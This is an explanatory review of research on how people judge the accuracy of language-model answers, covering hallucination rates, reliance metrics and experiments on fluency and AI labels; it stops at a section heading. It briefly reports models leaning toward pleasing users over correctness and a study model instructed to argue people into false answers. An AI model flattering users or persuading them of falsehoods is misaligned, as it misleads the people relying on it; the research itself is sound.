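# How People Calibrate Trust in Language-Model Answers: The Experimental Evidence

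## How people judge speakers, and why a language model is an unusual one

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a question or request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Many people use these programs to find information. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) cites a survey in which at least 46% of Americans reported using AI tools for this purpose. The answers are often right but sometimes wrong, and the person asking frequently has no easy way to tell which. It therefore matters whether people's trust in an answer, meaning their belief that it is likely to be right, rises and falls with the actual chance that it is right. Trust that does so is called calibrated. Psychologists and computer scientists study calibration by showing people answers of known accuracy and recording which ones they believe and which ones they act on, since the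 two can differ.

People have spent their lives deciding which other people to believe, and they bring the same habits to language models. The experiments with these models are therefore easiest to understand in light of how people judge each other.

### Checking the speaker and checking the claim

Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental checks people use to decide whether to believe what someone tells them. The standard account is *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010), which synthesizes work from philosophy, linguistics and psychology and reports no new experiment. It starts from a conflict of interest: listeners want information that is true and relevant, while speakers want to produce some effect in the listener and do best by saying whatever produces it, true or false. These aims often coincide, as when parents teach their children, but they differ often enough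 that a listener who believed everything would be easy to exploit.

Some of the checks concern the source. A good informant has to be competent, which means having genuine information to give, and benevolent, which means intending to share it. The same person can meet both conditions on one topic but not on another, or fail to meet them only on certain occasions. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, Joan is a reliable source on Japanese prints, but less reliable when she is selling one.

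Deciding how much to trust a speaker on each new topic and occasion takes effort, so people also rely on quick general impressions. In an experiment by Willis and Todorov, participants rated the trustworthiness of faces after seeing them either for a tenth of a second or for as long as they liked, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.73. These quick impressions may not be accurate, since people are poor at detecting lies from a speaker's manner, even with training and even when the liar is three years old.

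Listeners also check the content of what they are told. They can reject a contradiction or accept a valid proof no matter who the speaker is. Most claims are neither, so listeners check them for coherence with what they already believe. Suppose Andy thinks that Gil is a doctor and knows that medical training takes many years. If Lucy tells him that Gil is 22, he has to doubt either that Gil is a doctor or that Lucy is reliable, depending on how firmly he holds each belief. Checking content can therefore change how much a listener trusts the source.

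Sperber and colleagues argue that checking what a speaker says takes little effort, because understanding a sentence already brings some background knowledge to mind, and any conflict with that knowledge shows up as a by-product. The check is therefore limited to what comes to mind, and a listener who knows nothing about a subject has no knowledge that a false claim could contradict.

On this account, people check what they hear while they are understanding it. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues had argued instead that people first accept what they hear and only afterwards, if at all, reject it. They gave participants statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and followed each with a signal that it was true or false. When participants were distracted during the signal "false", they later tended to remember the statement as true. Sperber and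 colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna is not. In 2005, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar procedure with statements whose falsity would have had some relevance to participants, and the automatic acceptance disappeared. This reply is relevant to any laboratory study of belief, including studies with AI, because participants with no stake in a trivia question may check less than they would at home with a real problem.

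People can be vigilant in this sense and still trust others a great deal. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking through a crowded street, where people move freely among strangers because everyone watches everyone else a little, and watches closely only when somebody starts to weave.

### Why cheap speech stays mostly reliable

Speaking takes almost no effort, and a false sentence takes no more than a true one. Why don't people lie so often that nobody listens?

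Listeners discourage some lies by checking what they hear against what they already know. Memory probably discourages more. People who deal with one another repeatedly remember who misled them, and a speaker who gets caught loses some of the benefit of being believed later. A lie then benefits the speaker only if the immediate gain exceeds that loss, weighted by the chance of getting caught. Speakers differ in how much they care about the future, so some settle into a policy of truthfulness and others do not, and it helps listeners to keep track of which speakers are truthful.

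By age three, children prefer informants who have been accurate, and by age four they can predict that a dishonest informant will give false information. Vervet and rhesus monkeys stop acting on an individual's alarm calls after it has raised a series of false alarms, though Sperber and colleagues suspect that the monkeys merely come to treat those calls as noise.

Vigilance also gives speakers who expect doubt a motive to offer reasons, so that listeners can accept their claims on the merits. Speakers commit themselves to what they assert, and others can hold them to it. All of this depends on the speaker having something to lose and the listener eventually finding out whether the claim was true.

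### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes its answer one word, or part of a word, at a time. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting it until it predicts well which piece comes next. Given a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next piece, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers also train the model on human judgements of which replies are better, which makes its answers more useful and more agreeable. Many products add a web search so that the model can use the results.

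This loop doesn't guarantee that a likely continuation is true. On well-documented subjects it usually is, because the training text contains many true statements about them. Where the training text has little on a subject, the same procedure still produces a well-formed sentence with a plausible name and date. This can result in a hallucination, which is false or invented content that a language model presents as fact. Shao gives an example from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview, a feature that writes summaries for search results, presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact, though nobody at Google meant to mislead anyone.

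Some researchers use the word more narrowly. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, reserve it for claims that neither the model's training data nor the documents in its context support. The claim about the bees did have a source, so it would presumably not count. Readers cannot see that difference, so the wider sense is more useful for studying them.

A language model's false answers can read as well as its true ones because the same process produces both. People who don't know something tend to slow down, become vague or change the subject, but a model's grammar and tone can stay the same. Models do sometimes decline to answer. Fan and colleagues asked several models short questions about artworks and research papers, some invented and some real but obscure. The models declined more often on the invented items and gave more false answers about the obscure ones. The researchers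 guess that an invented title is absent from the training text, while an obscure real one appears just enough for the model to attempt an answer. If so, false answers are concentrated on the subjects that readers are least likely to know about themselves.

### How often leading models are wrong

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis revised in October 2026, adds points for correct answers, subtracts them for wrong ones, and leaves the score unchanged when a model declines to answer. Claude Fable 5.2, the top scorer, answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which leaves about 9% that it answered only partially or not at all. It therefore gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't get right.

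Artificial Analysis calls that last proportion the hallucination rate. The name can be misleading because the rate excludes questions the model gets right. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%. A model can also get a low rate by declining nearly everything, and the next-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

These questions are difficult, but models have improved at them quickly. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that leading models gave correct answers only slightly more often than wrong ones. The 2026 revision removed questions that had become too easy, so comparing scores from before and after it understates the improvement.

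How often a language model hallucinates depends at least as much on the task as on the model. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions in four fields, used a second language model to ask follow-ups, and required a citation for each factual claim. An automated judge then looked up the cited sources, in full text where it could. Without web search, Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, hallucinated in 26% of its coding replies, 45% of its claims about legal cases, 84% of those about research papers, and 86% of those about medical guidelines. With search, all four rates were between 29% and 33%, a slight increase for coding. The standard is strict, since a true statement counts against the model if the cited source does not support it.

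Error rates are much lower on easier material. On LongFact, an older test that asks for long answers on well-documented topics, models of the GPT-5 family had error rates of around 1% even without browsing. For ordinary ChatGPT conversations with browsing switched on, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports at least one major false claim in 4.8% of replies from gpt-5-thinking and 20.6% of replies from the older GPT-4o. Today's models would probably do better on all of these tests. The variation between tasks is a more durable finding than the individual rates, and it means that users can't rely on a single error rate. Fifty good answers about famous battles are only weak evidence that the model will be right about an obscure court ruling.

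Checking answers also takes a long time. To test their automated judge, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check about 120 claims from ten replies about research papers, which took them around ten hours.

### Honest non-signals

*The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) proposes that the checks people developed for judging one another may fail on a language model even when no one is deceiving anyone. Its central term is the "honest non-signal", a real feature of an AI system that does not carry the information it would carry in a human.

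Fluency is the clearest example of a cue that listeners use to judge a speaker. A person who talks about a complicated subject without hesitation, in good order and with the right vocabulary has usually thought about it, because talking that way is hard otherwise. Helping someone takes time and attention, so a listener can reasonably take it as a sign of goodwill. A listener also has less reason to suspect a lie from someone who appears to have nothing to sell. A language model is fluent and attentive with almost no effort, and it has nothing to sell. These features are real, which is why Maynard calls them honest, but the model's wrong answers are as polished as its right ones.

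Maynard replies to the objection that people have long experience of claims that take little effort to make. Maynard argues that listeners discount a seller's boast that a product is the best on the market because they can see that it took little effort and that the seller has an interest in making it. A model's reply looks like the product of effort and addresses the particular question. It also doesn't evidently come from someone with something to sell, although the company that runs the model may well have interests of its own.

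Disinterest fits the scheme less well than fluency does. Having no motive to deceive rules out deliberate falsehood, in a machine as in a person, but not errors from ignorance. Models are also trained on human approval, and Maynard cites work by Sharma and colleagues in which human evaluators sometimes preferred a well-written reply that agreed with the user to a correct one. Such training can therefore make a model lean towards pleasing its user without showing the signs by which people recognise a flatterer.

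The hypothesis has two parts. The first, that a model's fluency is a poor guide to its accuracy, has good support. The second is that people respond to that fluency as they would to a human speaker's. This could be false even if the first is true, because people might know not to trust a model's fluency. Maynard's evidence for the second part is mostly indirect, and he describes his framework as "hypothesis-generating". One study he relies on, with nearly 77,000 participants and 19 models, measured short-term shifts of opinion on particular topics, which doesn't show that people stopped checking what the models said.

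Maynard also raises the main counter-argument. Vigilance is partly evolved, but much of it is learned. People became suspicious of advertisements over the twentieth century, through exposure and warnings from one another, and they may learn to be suspicious of language models in the same way, but faster. He expects language models to bypass vigilance less when users have been warned, face a serious decision, know the subject well, compare the answer with other sources, or repeatedly see the model fail.

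That last condition matters a great deal. A buyer finds out fairly soon that the miracle cleaner doesn't clean, but someone who accepts a wrong date or a misdescribed court ruling may never discover the error, and so can't learn from it. Learning also requires a cue that correlates with accuracy. Experience could teach people to ignore fluency, but that alone would not tell them which of two equally fluent answers to believe. Experiments can test whether some other cue would.

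### Five checks

Five checks cover most of what listeners do with a human speaker and most of what experimenters have tried with a language model.

Listeners judge the content of a claim by whether it fits what they already know. This check requires no theory about who or what is speaking, so it should transfer to machines better than other ways of judging a speaker. However, a model's errors tend to be plausible because of how the model produces them.

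Confidence is how sure the speaker sounds. Even three-year-olds show some awareness that assertions can be stronger or weaker, and a person who asserts something firmly puts their reputation at some risk. A model can produce "certainly" as easily as "I'm not sure, but", and the wording helps a reader only if it reflects how likely the answer is to be wrong.

A speaker can also give backing for a claim, meaning reasons or sources. A listener who examines good backing can accept the conclusion without relying on the speaker. In Fan and colleagues' tests of Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, only 7% of its claims about research papers had a faulty reference, but in about 30% the cited source did not support the content. A reader who checks only that the paper exists will miss most of the errors.

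People can judge a source by its track record, meaning how often they have seen it be right, only if they notice its errors. With a language model, they also have to notice which kinds of question led to those errors.

Finally, listeners check a speaker's motives by asking what the speaker stands to gain. A human speaker can want things and can suffer for having misled others. When the speaker is a program, it is not obvious whether the question is about the program or the company that trained it, or whether users think to ask it at all.

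## How trust in answers is measured

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance means adopting a source's answer or acting on it. Experimenters usually measure trust by asking people for ratings and reliance by recording their choices. The ratings and choices often don't match, so one can't simply be substituted for the other.

### Why ratings and choices diverge

*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of tests and questionnaires about AI use, describes a 12-item trust questionnaire and a three-item short form that McGrath and colleagues validated for current AI systems. Scores on both changed when the researchers made a system more or less trustworthy, and scores on the short form predicted whether people intended to rely on the system.

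People's intentions can differ from their actions, though. In every condition of *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), between 38% and 44% of participants changed a decision from approval to rejection after talking to an AI. Of the kinds of trust the researchers measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted this reliance, and it did so weakly, with a coefficient of 0.21 compared with 0.48 for participants' existing views. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) had little trust in AI answers, citing hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but still relied on them heavily.

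Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people rely on a system for reasons other than trust, such as saving time or reducing their workload. Someone with a deadline may use a draft she doubts. Conversely, a nurse who thinks an AI is right 95% of the time may sensibly look up a drug dose anyway.

A general rating also can't show whether people trust true answers more than false ones. Someone who gives a chatbot six out of seven for trustworthiness may believe its true answers and doubt its false ones, or may believe everything about equally. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to collect a judgement on each answer and compare it with the truth. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that did so with various kinds of AI advice. They adopt a definition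 of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and then act on the difference.

### Two experimental designs

Twenty of the 22 experiments used some version of a design in which participants answer a question, see the AI's advice, and answer again. Psychologists developed this design to study advice between humans.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example that uses a language model. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. The advisor was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, so the researchers could control how often it was right. In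 the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time or never right, depending on the participant's group. Some participants were also told the correct answer after each conversation.

The first answer shows what the person would have said without help, but asking for it makes the situation a little artificial. People who have just committed to an answer may want to stick to it, whereas people at home often ask a language model because they don't have an answer yet.

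A one-shot rating design avoids this. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 participants questions together with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Each participant rated 40 answers. This is closer to ordinary use, but the ratings don't measure whether people would use an answer. Someone who gives an answer a 40% chance of being right may still reasonably adopt it if their own guess would be worse.

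Researchers can also study real conversations that take place outside experiments. These show what users write after an answer, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that they reveal little about users' private beliefs or later decisions. For example, a user who closes the window after a false answer may have believed it or given up on it.

### Counting what people accept

The simplest measures are two rates:

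Overreliance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers shown

Underreliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ right answers shown

The overreliance rate is the percentage of the AI's wrong answers that a person accepted, not of all its answers. If the AI gets 5 out of 100 answers wrong, an overreliance rate of 60% means the person accepted three wrong answers.

Acceptance itself can mislead, because a person whose final answer matches the AI's may have had that answer all along. The switch fraction deals with this by counting only cases of initial disagreement and asking how often the person went over to the AI's answer. It doesn't distinguish good switches from bad ones, however. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore adds two measures from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues:

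Relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong answer to right advice ÷ all cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice right

Relative self-reliance = right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases in which the first answer was right and the advice wrong

Trust can be measured by how often people follow a model's advice when it is right and how often they reject it when it is wrong. Someone who always follows the advice scores 100% on the first measure and zero on the second. Never following it reverses those scores, so only someone who can tell good advice from bad does well on both.

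Some people would switch without any advice, since a person who guessed the first time may guess differently the second. Jones and colleagues estimate how often this would happen as

Chance of switching = (1 − c) ÷ 2

where c is the participant's confidence in the first answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who is certain never switches by chance, and someone with no idea switches half the time. For the final conversation the researchers deliberately chose a question on which the participant had been unsure. Average confidence was 21%, so the baseline is (1 − 0.21) ÷ 2, or about 40%. An advisor that wins over 40% of participants on that question has not shown any power to persuade.

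The formula assumes that people who are unsure make a fresh guess the second time. If they tend to repeat their first guess to be consistent, the true baseline is lower than 40% and the formula understates the advisor's influence. Having a group answer twice with no advice in between would measure the baseline directly.

For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

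Suppose someone guesses that a town has 10,000 inhabitants, an AI says 20,000, and the person settles on 13,000. The weight of advice is the distance the person moved toward the advice divided by the distance between the advice and the first guess, here 3,000 ÷ 10,000, or 0.3. Zero means that the person ignored the advice and 1 means that they adopted it completely. The ratio becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first guess. Had the AI said 10,100, the same final answer would give a weight of 30, and had it said 10,000, the weight would be undefined. In one of its analyses, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore drops rounds in which the advice and the first guess differ by less than five units, then changes any remaining ratio below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. Such choices can affect the average weight, so averages from two studies are comparable only if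 the choices were similar. Like the switch fraction, the weight of advice doesn't measure whether people were right to move, which depends on the advice.

### Calibration and discrimination in ratings

When participants give the probability that an answer is correct, researchers can measure separately whether these probabilities are accurate on average and whether they are higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

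Expected calibration error (ECE) addresses the first. Researchers sort the ratings into bins, such as 50–60% and 60–70%. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the proportion of answers that were actually correct, ignoring the sign of the difference. They then average the differences, giving each bin a weight according to how many ratings it holds:

ECE = sum over bins of (ratings in bin ÷ all ratings) × |average confidence − accuracy|

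Suppose a reader rates 100 answers. She gives 50 of them a 90% chance of being right, and 35 of those (70%) are. She gives the other 50 a 60% chance, and 30 of those (60%) are right. The first bin is off by 0.20 and the second by 0. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10, where 0 would be perfect. The formula treats overestimates and underestimates the same, so we can't tell from the ECE alone whether people trusted too much or too little.

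The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, addresses the second question. The name comes from a graph that engineers drew for radar receivers, but the number has a simple meaning. Take one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The AUC is the probability that the right one received the higher rating:

AUC = pairs in which the right answer has the higher rating ÷ all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

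Ties usually count as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reader in the example scores about 0.55, so her ratings hardly separate right answers from wrong ones, even though they are only ten points off on average.

A user can have perfect calibration and no discrimination. If an AI is right 80% of the time and a user gives every answer an 80% chance of being right, the ECE is zero and the AUC is 0.5. The user's trust matches the AI's overall accuracy but doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. A low ECE is therefore not enough to show calibrated trust in the full sense, which requires trust to rise and fall with the chance that an answer is right.

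Steyvers and colleagues apply both measures to people and to the models themselves. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers read off the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option. For short written answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and took the probability of "true". Participants never saw these numbers. The comparison gives two gaps:

Calibration gap = people's ECE − the model's ECE

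Discrimination gap = the model's AUC − people's AUC

Both gaps were positive, so the models' internal probabilities contained information about their errors that readers did not get from the text. But the gaps are poor measures of how well people judge answers, because a gap would also shrink if the model's internal probabilities got worse while readers' judgment stayed the same.

### Separating discrimination from willingness to accept

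Signal-detection theory makes a similar separation for yes-or-no decisions. It supposes that each answer gives the reader some impression of being right, stronger or weaker, and that the reader accepts every answer whose impression exceeds a threshold. Right answers make a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply the theory to AI advice as follows. The hit rate H is the proportion of right answers that the person accepts, and the false-alarm rate FA is the proportion of wrong answers that the person accepts. These are simply one minus the underreliance rate, and the overreliance rate. Then

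d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The first measure, d′ (read "d-prime"), is discrimination: how far apart right and wrong answers are in the reader's mind, in units of their spread. At zero the reader can't tell them apart. The second, c, describes the threshold and has nothing to do with the c for confidence in the formula for chance switching. A negative c means that the person tends to accept, and a positive c that the person tends to reject.

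Some authors define a hit the other way round, as catching an error, which leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, uses this definition and describes a standard correction for small samples. If a person catches all five errors in a text, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. Adding 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors gives 5.5 ÷ 6, or about 0.92, which makes z(H) finite. The estimate is still rough with so few errors.

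### When accepting everything is reasonable

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, or 72 + 12 = 84 answers in total. The user separates right answers from wrong ones rather weakly, with a d′ of about 1.03 (z(0.9) − z(0.6) = 1.28 − 0.25), and leans heavily towards accepting, with a c of about −0.77. Judged by agreement rate alone, the user's trust would seem well matched to the AI's accuracy, because 84% is close to 80%.

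The user also rejects eight right answers and eight wrong ones. Rejecting a right answer always loses a point. Rejecting a wrong one gains a point only if the user then picks the correct option. If that happens half the time, the final score is 72 + 4, or 76. A user who accepted every answer would have scored 80.

The result depends on how good the AI is. Here is the same user, with the same habits, working with three different AIs:

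| AI's right answers out of 100 | Answers the user accepts | User's score | Score from accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 88.5 | 86.5 | 95 |
| 80 | 84 | 76 | 80 |
| 40 | 72 | 48 | 40 |

By acting on their doubts, the user gains eight points with the worst AI and loses eight and a half with the best. They break even with an AI that is right two-thirds of the time. The user's d′, a measure of how well they can tell right answers from wrong ones, is the same in all three cases.

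If the user can replace half of the wrong answers correctly, rejecting an answer pays only when its chance of being right is below one in three. When the AI gets 80 right, half of the answers this user rejects are right, so rejecting them is a mistake on average. When it gets 40 right, only four of the 28 rejected answers are, and rejecting them pays. (With two options per question, rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the correct one. The user would then score 80 with the second AI, exactly level with accepting everything, and 60 with the third.)

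A user with a d′ of 1.03 or less can hardly improve on blind acceptance by becoming more sceptical in general. If the AI gets 80 of 100 answers right, a user with a d′ of 1.03 does best by rejecting only the most suspicious answers, fewer than two in a hundred, for an expected score of about 80.2. The best expected score rises to about 83 with a d′ of 2 and to 90 with perfect discrimination.

Real data show the same pattern. In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, participants kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39% of those same cases.

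Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, developed a way to measure which of the two problems lowers people's scores more. They first calculate the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees both the human's answer and the AI's and always follows the one more likely to be right. They then do the same for a second ideal decision-maker, who must accept the AI's answer as often as the participants did but chooses the best occasions to accept it. The difference between the two ideal scores is the loss from accepting too often or too rarely, and the difference between the second ideal score and the participants' actual score is the loss from poor discrimination.

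Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used questions from the American law-school admission test. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did accept its answers more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from choosing poorly which answers to accept. Guo and colleagues' main estimate overstates how well an ideal decision-maker could do, because it in effect assumes that person knows how each question turned out, but a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

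People can also accept AI answers too rarely. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. People adopted the AI's answer in only 34% of cases when it correctly contradicted them, and kept their own in 80% of cases when it wrongly contradicted them. These figures imply a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, so people were poor at telling right AI answers from wrong ones and were also reluctant to change their minds. In one dataset, the AI detected fake hotel reviews with 87% accuracy and people with 51%, so people would have done better just by accepting its answers more often. The systems included deepfake detectors and a statistical model for predicting rearrest, so the results may not apply to language models. They also cover only disagreements, where people already had a reason to doubt the AI.

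Accepting nearly every answer can be the best policy for someone who knows little about a subject and has a language model that is usually right about it, so high trust is not in itself a failure of vigilance. Vigilance requires some way of knowing which answers to doubt. An experiment that measures only how much people trusted or accepted answers can't show whether they could tell which ones to doubt.

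The example counts every question equally, but in practice some matter more than others. When a wrong answer would do much more harm than a right one would do good, as with a drug dose, people should be less willing to accept answers, even from an accurate source. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* accordingly describes overreliance as a threshold for accepting answers that is too lenient for the stakes. Users who doubt an answer can also look up the correct one instead of guessing, which makes doubt more useful but takes time.

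### Limits of the experiments

Experimenters need errors to study, and accurate models make few. Some researchers, such as Jones and colleagues, plant errors. Others choose questions the model is likely to get wrong. Steyvers and colleagues sampled questions across the whole range of model confidence, including the low end, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. OpenAI's figures showed that major errors are far rarer in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. This difference matters because, as the table above shows, a habit of doubting that helps with an AI that is right 40% of the time is harmful with one that is right 95% of the time. People may also look less carefully for errors they rarely see.

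Selecting difficult questions can make sensible people look overconfident. Suppose participants know from experience that a model is right about 80% of the time and rate its answers accordingly. If the researcher has picked questions on which it is right 55% of the time, the ratings will seem 25 points too high. The AUC is less affected because it depends only on the order of the ratings. Researchers often also choose questions that participants can't answer themselves. Jones and colleagues wanted questions that people found hard, and students in a preliminary test got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing.

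Errors that researchers tell a model to make may differ from those it makes on its own. Jones and colleagues told the model to persuade people of false answers as effectively as it could, and it sometimes had trouble defending them coherently. It isn't obvious whether its arguments would be more or less convincing than those of a model that was simply mistaken.

The models tested also go out of date. Steyvers and colleagues used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and Jones and colleagues used GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. Error rates from these studies are a poor guide to current models. Findings about how people respond to a confident tone or a long explanation may stay relevant longer, although Ibrahim and colleagues argue that errors become harder to detect as models improve. If they are right, older studies overstate how well people can now tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

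Most participants have little at stake. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople or online workers, nearly half used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven only simulated the AI. Low stakes may make people check less than they normally would, as in the experiments with Hopi words. Experimenters also often forbid participants to look things up, which is how people usually check answers.

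Nearly all these measures assume that an answer is right or wrong and that a person either accepts or rejects it. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that conversations with language models don't work like that. A user may keep one paragraph of a reply, ask a follow-up question about another, and adopt the model's framing of the problem without noticing. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, tried a measure for longer texts. They asked people to plan events such as a camping trip, offered them an AI-written plan, and measured reliance as the similarity between the two plans. They also removed one important step from each AI plan to see whether people would notice. Similarity is an imperfect measure because any two sensible plans for a camping trip will share some items, such as a tent, even if neither was based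 on the other.

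## What people assume from the AI label, speed and fluent style

Before readers check an answer, they usually know what wrote it, how quickly it arrived and how easily it reads. People judge human speakers by the same cues. Experimenters can vary each cue while keeping the content constant, so any change in trust must come from it.

### How people use speed and ease

People tend to answer quickly when they know the answer and hesitate when they are unsure, and observers use this to judge confidence. In the first of seven experiments that Colombatto and Fleming (2026) report in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, participants watched another person make a series of choices and rated how confident the person seemed in each. They rated faster choices as more confident. They also took difficulty into account, treating an easy question as a reason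 for confidence only when the person got it right. People's own confidence follows the same pattern, since people who get an easy question wrong often notice.

Response speed is a much poorer guide with a language model because it depends on the model's size, how busy the company's computers are, and whether the model writes out its reasoning before answering. A false date can appear as quickly as a true one. People seem to draw the inference anyway. When Colombatto and Fleming told participants that they were watching a robot, speed affected the ratings slightly more than it did for a person.

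Ease of reading is a separate cue. Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easy information feels to take in. It describes the reader's experience, whereas Maynard's argument about honest non-signals concerned the speaker's fluency, though polished prose provides both.

Statements that are easy to process tend to feel true. *Processing of veracity cues* (Antes, Schwan and Huff, 2025) describes an experiment in which Reber and Schwarz asked people to judge whether factual statements were true after reading them once. Some statements were printed on white in black and others in yellow, which is hard to read. People judged the yellow statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the black ones more often than that, whether or not they were true. Repetition has a similar effect. According to *Illusory implications*, a statement is easier to process when people have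 met it before, and they take that ease as a sign of truth. This account is an alternative to Gilbert's view that people at first believe whatever they hear.

Relying on ease can be reasonable. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* compares it to expecting a good mark after an exam that felt easy, a feeling that is sometimes wrong but right often enough to be useful. According to *People with Easier to Pronounce Names Promote Truthiness of Claims*, ease influences judgements most when people know little about the subject and have nothing better to go on, which is often the case when someone consults a chatbot.

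People can also learn to read the cue differently. Antes and colleagues describe a later experiment in which Unkelbach had participants practise on material where the hard-to-read statements tended to be the true ones. Afterwards, they judged hard-to-read statements true more often than easy ones. Chatbot users could in principle relearn what fluent writing indicates in the same way, but they rarely get practice in which ease of reading and truth are reliably related.

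If a model's right and wrong answers read equally well, their fluency has no effect on discrimination (d′), but it could still lower readers' threshold for accepting them. The size of this effect may depend on what else readers see. Antes and colleagues mention a finding by Nadarevic and colleagues that people associate green with truth and red with falsehood only when both colours appear in the same context. If fluency works the same way, a chatbot's polished prose would affect acceptance most when readers compare it with a clumsy forum post, and would have little effect when every answer is equally polished.

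Making text harder to read does not reliably make people more careful. Alter found that people who read questions in an awkward font were more likely to reconsider their first, intuitive answer, but later researchers have doubted how robust the effect is. Besides fluency, length also matters. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made readers more confident in an answer.

### The same behaviour from a person and a machine

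Colombatto and Fleming isolated the effect of the label by showing people identical behaviour and changing only its stated source. In the first experiment, participants had to choose which of two squares of random black and white dots also contained a faint pattern of stripes. They then watched "another person" and "a robot" do the same task and rated how confident each seemed in every choice, from 0 to 100.

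The researchers matched each participant with one of 20 people who had done the task earlier, and used that person's accuracy and response times to generate the behaviour of both the human agent and the robot. Participants still rated the robot as more confident than the human agent, by about eight and a half points.

The researchers then varied the set-up. In the second experiment, the accuracy came from a neural network, a program that learns from examples, and both agents responded in about a quarter of a second. In the third, the researchers removed the pictures of the agents and called the machine "a computer algorithm". The fourth tested general knowledge by asking which of two countries has the larger (or smaller) population, and the sixth asked which emotion a face showed. In both, participants saw choices that real people had made earlier, each randomly attributed to the person or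 the algorithm.

| Experiment | Participants | What the agents did | Average rating, human | Average rating, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 | Found the stripes, with human timing | 45.7 | 54.2 |
| 2 | 109 | Found the stripes, with fast machine timing | 52.1 | 64.2 |
| 3 | 56 | Same as 2, with "algorithm" instead of "robot" | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| 4 | 59 | Compared the populations of two countries | 59.1 | 63.2 |
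| 6 | 60 | Named the emotion in a face | 70.3 | 69.9 |

The second experiment has the largest gap, but its "person" responded at almost the same high speed every time, so some participants may have doubted that they were watching a human. The fourth experiment is the closest to asking a chatbot a factual question, and its gap was only four points. Participants could judge those answers partly from their own knowledge, which may have reduced the label's effect.

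At the end of the first four experiments, participants also rated the machine as more trustworthy and more competent than the person. In the first experiment, the robot's advantage in competence (0.70 standard deviations) was about twice its advantage in trustworthiness (0.33).

The gap in perceived confidence was widest at the start, especially among participants who had just watched the person. It narrowed as participants saw more of the machine's choices, but it didn't disappear. This suggests that people initially expected the machine to be confident and only partly revised that expectation when it performed no better than a human.

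### Taking a machine's advice

The fifth experiment measured choices instead of ratings. The 52 participants first looked for the stripes on their own, then saw what another person or an algorithm had chosen and could change their answer. The advisor disagreed with them on 36% of trials, and they switched on 30% of those. The estimated odds of switching were about four times as high when the advisor was an algorithm as when it was a person.

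The two advisors were equally accurate, so participants had nothing to gain by favouring the algorithm, yet they gave its advice more weight. They may have done so because the algorithm seemed more confident, but the experiment didn't measure how confident either advisor seemed. Participants may instead have believed that the algorithm was more often right.

### Where the difference disappears

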